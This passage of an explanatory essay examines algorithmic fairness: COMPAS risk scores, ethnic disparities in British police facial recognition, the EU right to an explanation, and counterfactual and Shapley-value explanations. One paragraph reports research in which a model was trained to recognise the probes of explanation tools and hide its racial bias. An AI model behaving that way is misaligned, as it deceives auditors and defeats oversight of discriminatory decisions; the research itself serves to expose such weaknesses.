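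Room A happens to have 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, only calibration holds.

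One counterexample is enough to support Hedden's conclusion that the other criteria are not necessary for fairness. This counts against Northpointe as well as ProPublica, since equal predictive value is one of those criteria. But race differs from a randomly assigned room because, as Hedden acknowledges, it affects people's lives and therefore the features that a score uses. Critics of the argument, in a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accept that the criteria are not necessary for every system but say that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. Hedden also allows that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness.

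Northpointe's defence rebuts the claim that unequal error rates prove bias, because with unequal base rates an unbiased score would also have produced a gap. It doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, and the errors still harm Black defendants more. A county can reduce that harm without using separate thresholds, by detaining fewer people of any race or by attaching milder consequences to a high score. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help. In that setting the harmful mistake is to miss someone, which COMPAS did more often with white defendants.

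### Arrests are not crimes

So far "reoffended" has meant that the police made a new arrest. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, arrest records will make that group look more dangerous than it is. This is label bias, an error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that it is worst for low-level offences such as minor drug use, where Black and white people who do the same thing are arrested at different rates.

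Suppose half the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, and the police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 30%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group as riskier, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and comparing the scores with arrest records cannot reveal the problem.

This weakens Northpointe's defence more than ProPublica's criticism. If police miss more white offenders than Black ones, equal scores do not mean equal risk of committing a crime. Some of the white defendants ProPublica counted as false positives would then be reoffenders who were not caught, so the true gap in false positive rates would probably be wider than it reported. Nobody knows how large the effect is in Broward County, but it could be substantial, since Chouldechova cites national figures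 from 2015 showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes.

The usual remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less prone to this bias, but that doesn't fix COMPAS. ProPublica found that its violence score had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and that only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years. A court that relies on such a score should at least know which outcome it predicts and how the police record that outcome.

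### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

People arguing about whether COMPAS was fair took for granted that it predicted well. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested this by recruiting 400 people online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and previous offences, and guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Always guessing "no" would have been right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's data.

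Dressel and Farid then built a formula with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. It matched COMPAS almost exactly in accuracy and in the gap between Black and white defendants. The other inputs to COMPAS therefore add very little, which supports the wider case for simple models over black boxes. The result also shows that a simple, open formula can produce nearly the same racial gap.

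The finding about untrained people has held up less well. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But they pointed out that Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether it was right, and judges don't get feedback that quickly. They ran further versions with 645 participants in all. For violent crime, which only 11% of defendants later committed, people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime.

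Lin's team avoided this problem by comparing rankings, using a rival tool called LSI-R and longer descriptions of each offender. In a group where 9% returned to prison, the half that people ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned. The half that LSI-R ranked as riskiest contained 74%, and the half that a simple statistical model ranked as riskiest contained 80%. The researchers behind the earlier study contested the new results, according to Scientific American, and neither team tested judges. Statistical tools probably predict better than intuition in conditions like those of a court, but a court can probably get most of the benefit from a formula short enough to print on a card.

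### A secret score in sentencing

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in a case that involved fleeing from the police. Loomis appealed because the judge had considered a COMPAS score. He argued that this violated his right to due process, since Northpointe kept its formula secret and a defendant could not challenge its scientific validity. He also objected that the assessment took sex into account.

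The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016, holding that a judge may consider the score "if used properly". Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* reports that officials must warn judges that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices also acknowledged concerns about race, citing ProPublica's analysis among others. In the court's view, the score had not decided the sentence, because the judge had other grounds for it. The court also reasoned that taking sex into account makes the score more accurate, which benefits defendants too, and this is consistent with the Broward evidence on women.

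The ruling's weakness is its reliance on warnings. A judge who is told that the tool is untested in Wisconsin still doesn't know how often people there with a score of 8 reoffend, and so cannot tell how much to discount the score. A local validation study would measure that rate. Warnings also don't meet the Wisconsin Supreme Court's own demand that the justice system "continuously assess the use of these tools".

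ProPublica could measure error rates without knowing the formula, because that takes only scores and outcomes. The secrecy matters more to individual defendants. Northpointe gave ProPublica examples of the factors in its formula, such as education and employment, but not the calculations. A defendant can dispute a wrong answer on the questionnaire but cannot find out how much it changed the score, or argue that the formula gives some factor too much weight. Opacity in court therefore harms defendants directly, as well as making bias harder to find.

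### Risk scores up to 2026

Courts continued to use risk scores after the controversy. *Algorithmic fairness*, an article from August 2025, says judges and parole boards relied on them increasingly over the preceding decade. Research has shifted from the scores to how officials use them. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) treats error rates as a useful diagnostic that may reveal discrimination somewhere in the system, but not as a constraint that designers should impose on an algorithm.

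When Kentucky introduced risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. The research that Narayanan cites traces this to a difference in how judges responded to the scores, which no test of the score alone could have detected. Judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient when they had the scores, and judges in more racially mixed urban areas did so to a lesser extent.

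Narayanan also asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Jailing people before trial for what they might do needs its own justification, and much of that justification concerns where to set the risk threshold. A 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and others suggested that an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime, or reduce crime by up to 25% with no more jailing, while also narrowing racial disparities. The simulation did not address how much jailing is justified for a given reduction in crime.

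Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson studied that question in 2022 by asking people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. They concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a county that jails defendants based on a risk score is wronging many of them, both Black and white, whichever fairness criterion the score meets.

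## Police facial recognition in Britain and error rates that differ by ethnicity

COMPAS scores people the police have already arrested, whereas facial recognition can affect who becomes a suspect. British police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account of an official inspection published by the face-matching vendor CaraComp. The software they used produces false matches far more often for some ethnic groups than for others. Police chiefs had known this for more than a year when it became public.

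### How a face search works

Facial recognition software uses a neural network to turn a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. To run a search, the software compares the unknown person's list with the list for every face in a database and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring faces, excluding any below a threshold.

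If few of the training photographs show people from a group, the software may represent their faces with similar lists of numbers, which makes it more likely to mistake one person for another.

British police use facial recognition mainly in two ways. In a retrospective search, officers take an image from a security camera, phone or doorbell after a crime and compare it with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations. In live scanning, cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live scanning as of March 2026.

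A false match during live scanning may lead officers to stop an innocent passer-by. In a retrospective search, the person at risk is someone in the database, who may never have been convicted of anything and may live at the other end of the country.

### Gender Shades and the NIST tests

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not test identification, and a program can be bad at guessing a person's sex but good at recognising that person, so these figures are not evidence of how often the police get a wrong match.

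The study did prompt NIST to examine identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST published its results in late 2019. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) reports that false positives could differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100. But the algorithms varied widely, and NIST noted that the most equitable ones in database searches were also among the most accurate.

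NIST still tests new algorithms and breaks down the results by sex, age and region of origin. Error rates differ widely between groups even for the leading algorithms. CaraComp, citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the top system in March 2025 had a false positive rate for West African women over 65 that was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

That ratio compares two extreme groups and does not measure how common the errors are. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different Eastern European men. The rate for the older West African women would then be about one in 2,800, which may be tolerable at a passport gate that compares a traveller with one photograph. A police search makes 19 million comparisons, so even one error in a million would produce 19 false matches. Police therefore need a much stricter threshold than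 a passport gate.

### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The best public evidence on the British system is *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the laboratory to test the algorithm used with the Police National Database. The algorithm is a 2020 version of software by the German company Cognitec.

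The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets under 18. Of the volunteers, 168 were white, 111 were Black, 98 were Asian and 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. The database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between the three main ethnic groups.

The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510. They also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one such match. In the table below, the second column gives the share of people in the database whom the software found, and the other columns give false positive identification rates.

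| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black subjects was more than 100 times the rate for white subjects. This ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that all the false matches for white subjects came from one volunteer's photographs. But a gap clearly exists, since chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand tests.

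The rate also varied by sex and age. At the same threshold it was 0.4% for Black men, so nearly all of the Black subjects' disadvantage fell on women. Among Asian subjects it was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, though that difference could be due to chance. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

The test probably understates how often false matches occur in practice. The real database is about 100 times as large, and each extra face is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. The volunteers' photographs were also sharp and close up, unlike many frames from security cameras.

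### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone and narrows the gap between groups in percentage points. Between 0.75 and 0.85, the gap between Black and white subjects shrinks from 21 points to less than one. But the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about 10 at 0.75 to over 100 at 0.8, because false matches for white people disappear first. Judged by the ratio alone, 0.75 therefore looks fairer than 0.8, even though it wrongly matches far more Black people.

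Raising the threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database. Going from 0.8 to 0.85 would have lost the correct match in 1.6% of searches for such people while removing over 90% of the false matches, which seems worthwhile. Raising it to 0.9 removes the remaining false matches but creates a different inequality, because the software then misses 13% of Black subjects, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. A better algorithm could resolve this conflict, unlike the one over COMPAS, which follows from unequal base rates.

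Police chiefs faced this choice in September 2024, when they learned of the laboratory's findings. Wilding and Boffey use internal documents to describe the response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later.

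A fall that large would be a serious loss if most of the missing matches were correct. Blurry images lower the scores of true matches, so a high threshold makes the police miss more of them in real cases than in the laboratory. But many of the lost leads may have been worthless. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reported 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, about 2%, although some of those searches used a separate database of child abuse images. The police could have settled the question by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds and counting how many offenders the higher one missed.

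The threshold also need not be the same in every case. Detectives investigating a murder might reasonably look through 200 weak matches, but doing so for a stolen bicycle is hard to justify.

The police and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. This implies a threshold of 0.8 or lower, if it is one of those in the table, and the disparities at those thresholds are large. The *Summary* describes these disparities as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

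The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, also did not know about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Measuring the bias did little good while the people who could have objected to it could not see the results.

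### From rates to people

Forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month, or 300,000 a year. Suppose that in half of them the person pictured is not in the database, and that the people in those 150,000 searches have the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested. (The first assumption is invented; the second uses arrest figures from the laboratory's report.) Multiplying by the laboratory's error rates gives the number of searches that would return a false match:

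| Person pictured | Searches | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 103,800 | about 0 | 1,660 |
| White women | 20,000 | 20 | 640 |
| Asian men | 10,900 | 575 | 1,715 |
| Asian women | 1,000 | 30 | 210 |
| Black men | 12,900 | 50 | 800 |
| Black women | 1,500 | 150 | 585 |
| All | 150,000 | about 830 | about 5,600 |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Asian and Black people make up less than a fifth of the total but produce nearly all the false matches. Black women have the highest error rate, but Asian men account for the most false matches because the police search for many more of them. The figure of 575 is approximate because the rate used to calculate it has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

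The people whom the software wrongly returns usually belong to the same group as the person pictured. These numbers measure searches, not arrests. In each search counted, an officer would see at least one innocent person's face and have to decide what to do about it.

### The case for police use

Police forces argue that face searches solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. The *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted to 79 burglaries after a retrospective search identified him, and another search that took ten minutes to identify one of several men who had broken into a vulnerable woman's home. Police in London arrested over 1,300 suspects with the help of live scanning between January 2024 and September 2025, according to New Statesman (2026).

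These are real benefits, and a ban would also harm some people. But arrest totals do not show how many of the suspects the police would have caught anyway. Similarly, the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon, in south London, during a trial of fixed live facial recognition cameras, but crime there might have fallen without them.

Better software is the most promising way to reduce the disparity. In Home Office tests, the police search algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches after its 2021 update. Cognitec has updated its product several times since the 2020 version. The Home Office has also bought a different algorithm, which it says shows no significant variation between groups at suitable settings. In late 2025 it expected to introduce this algorithm in 2026, but it now says forces can have it from 2027, and the police have continued to search with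 the old one.

Live scanning needs its own tests because it uses different algorithms and images. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes one such test, again by the National Physical Laboratory. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live scanning after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

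### Whether human checks remove the disparity

The government's main defence of the old algorithm is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks again, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before acting. According to National Police Chiefs' Council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025.

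These checks surely remove many false matches, but that is not enough to remove the disparity. Suppose officers reject 90% of false matches for every ethnic group. In the example above, the 830 searches at a threshold of 0.8 would fall to 83, and nearly all of them would still be for Asian and Black people. To remove the disparity, officers would have to be much better at spotting errors for the groups where the software makes the most.

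Human checking may well widen the difference in error rates between ethnic groups. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, and most British police officers are white. The task is also unusually hard, because the software searches millions of photographs and picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect. The National Physical Laboratory left human checking out of its test, so nobody has measured how much checking helps each group.

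In November 2026, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported that some officers using retrospective searches had "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks", as quoted by CaraComp. About 74% of searches returned at least one possible match, so officers had many chances to make this mistake. HMICFRS also found that forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which meant that people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

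Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the same inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search available databases before closing any investigation that has a suitable image. The two positions are compatible, but more searches mean more false matches unless the software or the checking improves.

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a British Asian software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away, after a mistaken face match got past the human checks (Wilding, 2026). One case cannot show how often this happens. The lack of earlier reports of wrongful arrests is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because incomplete records make mistakes hard to trace and nobody knows how many people police have questioned but not arrested after a false match. The Association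 of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025) had attributed the absence of known harm to luck more than to design.

### The 2026 legal framework

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a law to replace the current patchwork of rules. Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the main proposals:

- Anyone supplying or using the technology in law enforcement will need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
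- A new independent watchdog will oversee police use, and in extreme cases can seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.
- Police use must be proportionate and based on intelligence, so officers may scan an area only if they believe wanted people could be there.
- The government will write a legal code of practice for the police, and a separate one for shops and other businesses.

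The framework, which is not yet law, will cover other public bodies as well as the police, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed it in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said it leaves open who will judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

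The announcement also sets no pass mark for the bias test. One is needed because the police kept using the old algorithm after it had been independently tested, and a rule that only required testing would have allowed them to do so.

A system should not pass merely because a test finds no statistically significant difference between groups, since small tests are less likely to find one. The National Physical Laboratory nevertheless accepts this as one way for a system to count as equitable. At a threshold of 0.85, it measured a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but judged the variation between groups too small to be significant. Even if the software had made no false matches for any of the 60 Black women in the test, up to about 5% of Black women could still be prone to them. A test of this size therefore could not support the Home Office's description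 of its new algorithm as "without bias".

A usable rule would set the largest acceptable gap in false positive rates between ethnic groups, in percentage points, and require enough volunteers to detect it. Testers would measure the gap at the threshold the police use, with a database of realistic size and images as poor as those from real cases. Forces would also have to record what happened after every match, including the ethnicity of anyone wrongly matched, so that the watchdog could find out how well the human checks work.

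## A refused phone contract and what counts as an explanation

Researchers can count a face-matching system's errors without knowing how it works, but someone who wants to challenge a single decision needs to know the reason for it. An Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK, took legal action to get an explanation after a mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough.

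Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

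The agency told CK little except that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what information the agency had to give her.

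### What the court required

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even if the system is complicated, the company must give an explanation that is concise and easy to understand and that shows them which of their data the system used.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer. The CJEU said neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different data. In NIST's terms, such a statement is closer to interpretability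 than to transparency.

The court was right that most customers could do little with a formula, but a short explanation is harder to check. "We gave these facts equal weight" is short and clear, yet it seems to have been a poor account of the score that led the phone company to refuse CK a contract. The CJEU said the agency must also explain why the actual result differed from the one it had sent her.

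Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that says this has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, notes that the Vienna court still has to settle the dispute. CK got more than Eric Loomis did in Wisconsin, because in Europe somebody independent can look at the secret, while the judges in Wisconsin had only a warning that the COMPAS formula was secret.

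In an earlier case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. The ruling is known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, therefore has to comply with Article 22.

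### Proposed changes to these rights

The rights are still in force, but they may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the proposal would turn Article 22 from a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act are separate.

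EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, because it seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still said that companies may automate decisions that a person could make. It also gave examples of abusive requests for personal data, such as a request that the sender offers to withdraw in return for a benefit.

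That example is reasonable, but a broad power to refuse requests would be harmful, because people get explanations by making requests. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work (Turki, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, 2026). The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

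### Models simple enough to read

The easiest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues developed a program that searches for the best short list of rules for a set of data. On the Broward County data it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
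3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see which rule applied, point out if the court has counted someone else's offence, or object that the first rule treats men and women differently. The list needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe how it works.

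### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "with €5,000 more income you would have passed". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 to explain automated decisions without revealing how the model works. The CJEU's suggestion is very similar.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for altered data x′ that are as close as possible to the customer's real data x but get the score the customer needed, y′. It makes

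λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as it can. Here f is the model and d is a measure of distance. The number λ sets how heavily the program penalises missing the target score, and the program raises it until the score is close enough.

The explanation a customer gets depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose she scores 40 when the pass mark is 50, and each extra €1,000 of income adds 2 points while each extra year at the same address adds 4. She could pass with €5,000 more income or with two and a half more years at her address. To compare euros with years, the program might divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between customers. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 and time at an address by three years, the changes come to 0.5 and 0.83. The program then reports the smaller change, which is the one in income, even though the customer might find it much easier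 to stay where she is.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual, which is a big advantage over other explanations of complicated models. A regulator can enter the altered data and see whether the customer passes.

But a true counterfactual can still mislead. If the customer would also have passed the check had she been a man, the statement about income is still true, and the company would prefer to send her that explanation. A regulator should therefore run its own comparisons, including one that changes only the applicant's sex. Even that comparison won't detect discrimination through facts correlated with sex, such as part-time work.

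### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among the facts that produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 in a method called SHAP, which is now one of the most widely used explanation methods.

The method reveals the facts about a customer one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. The change can depend on which facts came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order. For a fact i among n facts, the Shapley value is

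φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of facts that leaves out i. |S| is the number of facts in the set, and v(S) is the expected score when only those facts are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i.

Take a customer whose expected score is 50 with nothing known, 60 with only her income known, 45 with only her address known, and 40 with both. There are two possible orders:

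| Order | Change from income | Change from address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Address first | 40 − 45 = −5 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +2.5 | −12.5 |

The two values add up to −10, the gap between her score of 40 and the starting point of 50. This property, called completeness, is a large part of the method's appeal.

A customer could also easily misread the result in this example. She would learn that her income counted slightly in her favour, yet adding her income when the model already has her address lowers her score by 5. She might also conclude that without the 12.5 points for her address she would have scored 52.5, when the expected score without her address is 60.

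Another difficulty is deciding what "not known" means. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills the gaps with other people's data and averages the scores. It can draw those values from all customers, but this produces unlikely combinations, such as a student's age with a pensioner's work history. If it draws them only from customers who resemble this one in the known facts, a fact the model never uses can get some of the credit because it helps to predict one the model does use. Both choices are defensible, and they can give the same customer different explanations.

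### Evidence that explanations mislead

Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps meant to highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods of making these maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the network has learned and so should change the heat map a lot. It did with some methods, but with two popular ones, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the map hardly changed even when much of the network was random. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so they looked convincing whatever the network had learned.

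Different methods also give different explanations of the same decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six of them in 2022 on data sets that included the Broward records, and found that they often differed on which facts mattered most and on whether a fact raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they ran into such disagreements, and most had no principled way of resolving them. A company could choose whichever method makes its model look best.

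A dishonest company could go further and hide a model's bias from the methods used to explain it. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that would judge real Broward defendants purely by race. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, work by feeding a model many artificial cases, so Slack's team trained their model to recognise such cases and give them harmless answers. The explanations then often showed an irrelevant fact, instead of race, as the reason for the model's judgments.

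*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, which Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim published in PNAS in 2024, gives the most general result. It covers methods that, like Shapley values, are both complete and linear. Linear means that the contributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's contributions. If the model comes from a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, a user who relies on these methods to predict how it will respond to a change in its input can do no better than random guessing.

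To see why, suppose two lenders score customers by income alone, and the average score is 50 with both. A customer who earns €15,000 scores 40 with both, so income contributes −10 either way. The first lender's score rises steadily with income, while the second lender's falls until €18,000 and then rises. A raise of €2,000 would help the customer with the first lender and hurt her with the second, but she cannot tell from the −10 which lender she is dealing with.

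The theorem describes what can happen in the worst case. If the model simply adds or subtracts points for each fact, Shapley values are a good guide to which facts helped. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For a refused customer, that largely means checking counterfactuals.

Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice when a system is wrong. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With help from a deliberately biased AI model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps showing that the model relied on the wrong parts of the X-ray, their accuracy still fell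 by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

Wrong explanations can do damage even when the advice is right. In an experiment with 160 people, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues found that those who saw incorrect explanations alongside correct advice picked up faulty reasoning and did worse when they later worked alone.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

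Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. Her main argument was that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box, and any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether their own decision was misdescribed.

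She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or past offences, she argues, a careful developer can usually find a readable model that does about as well as the best black box. One reason to expect this is that many different models tend to fit such data almost equally well, and some are likely to be simple. The Broward rules are one example, and credit scoring provides another. In 2018, Rudin's team entered a readable model in a competition on explaining black-box models of loan risk, and it performed about as well as the black boxes they tried.

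Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs and speech, where a single pixel or sound means little and the best systems are large neural networks. She and her colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples, but a person still has to trust the network's measure of how similar the parts are.

Readable models don't necessarily make people better at spotting errors either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its big mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is a reason not to rely on readability as a safeguard for the person using the system. It is a much weaker objection to readability for a refused customer, who has only one decision to check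 and a strong reason to check it carefully.

Companies can object that a readable model is easy to copy and easy to game. Copying is a real risk, and a regulator has to weigh it. How much gaming matters depends on what the model rewards. Lenders want customers to pay bills on time, even if they do it to raise their scores, but a score that people can raise by changing their email address was already a poor measure.

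### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known reply to demands for explanation is the philosopher Alex John London's 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. They prescribe these drugs because trials show that they work. London argues that when causes are not fully understood, as is often the case in medicine, putting explanation ahead of accuracy could harm patients.

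The history of medicine supports him in another way, because good explanations have misled doctors. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed an obvious treatment after a heart attack, until a large trial found that two of them increased deaths.

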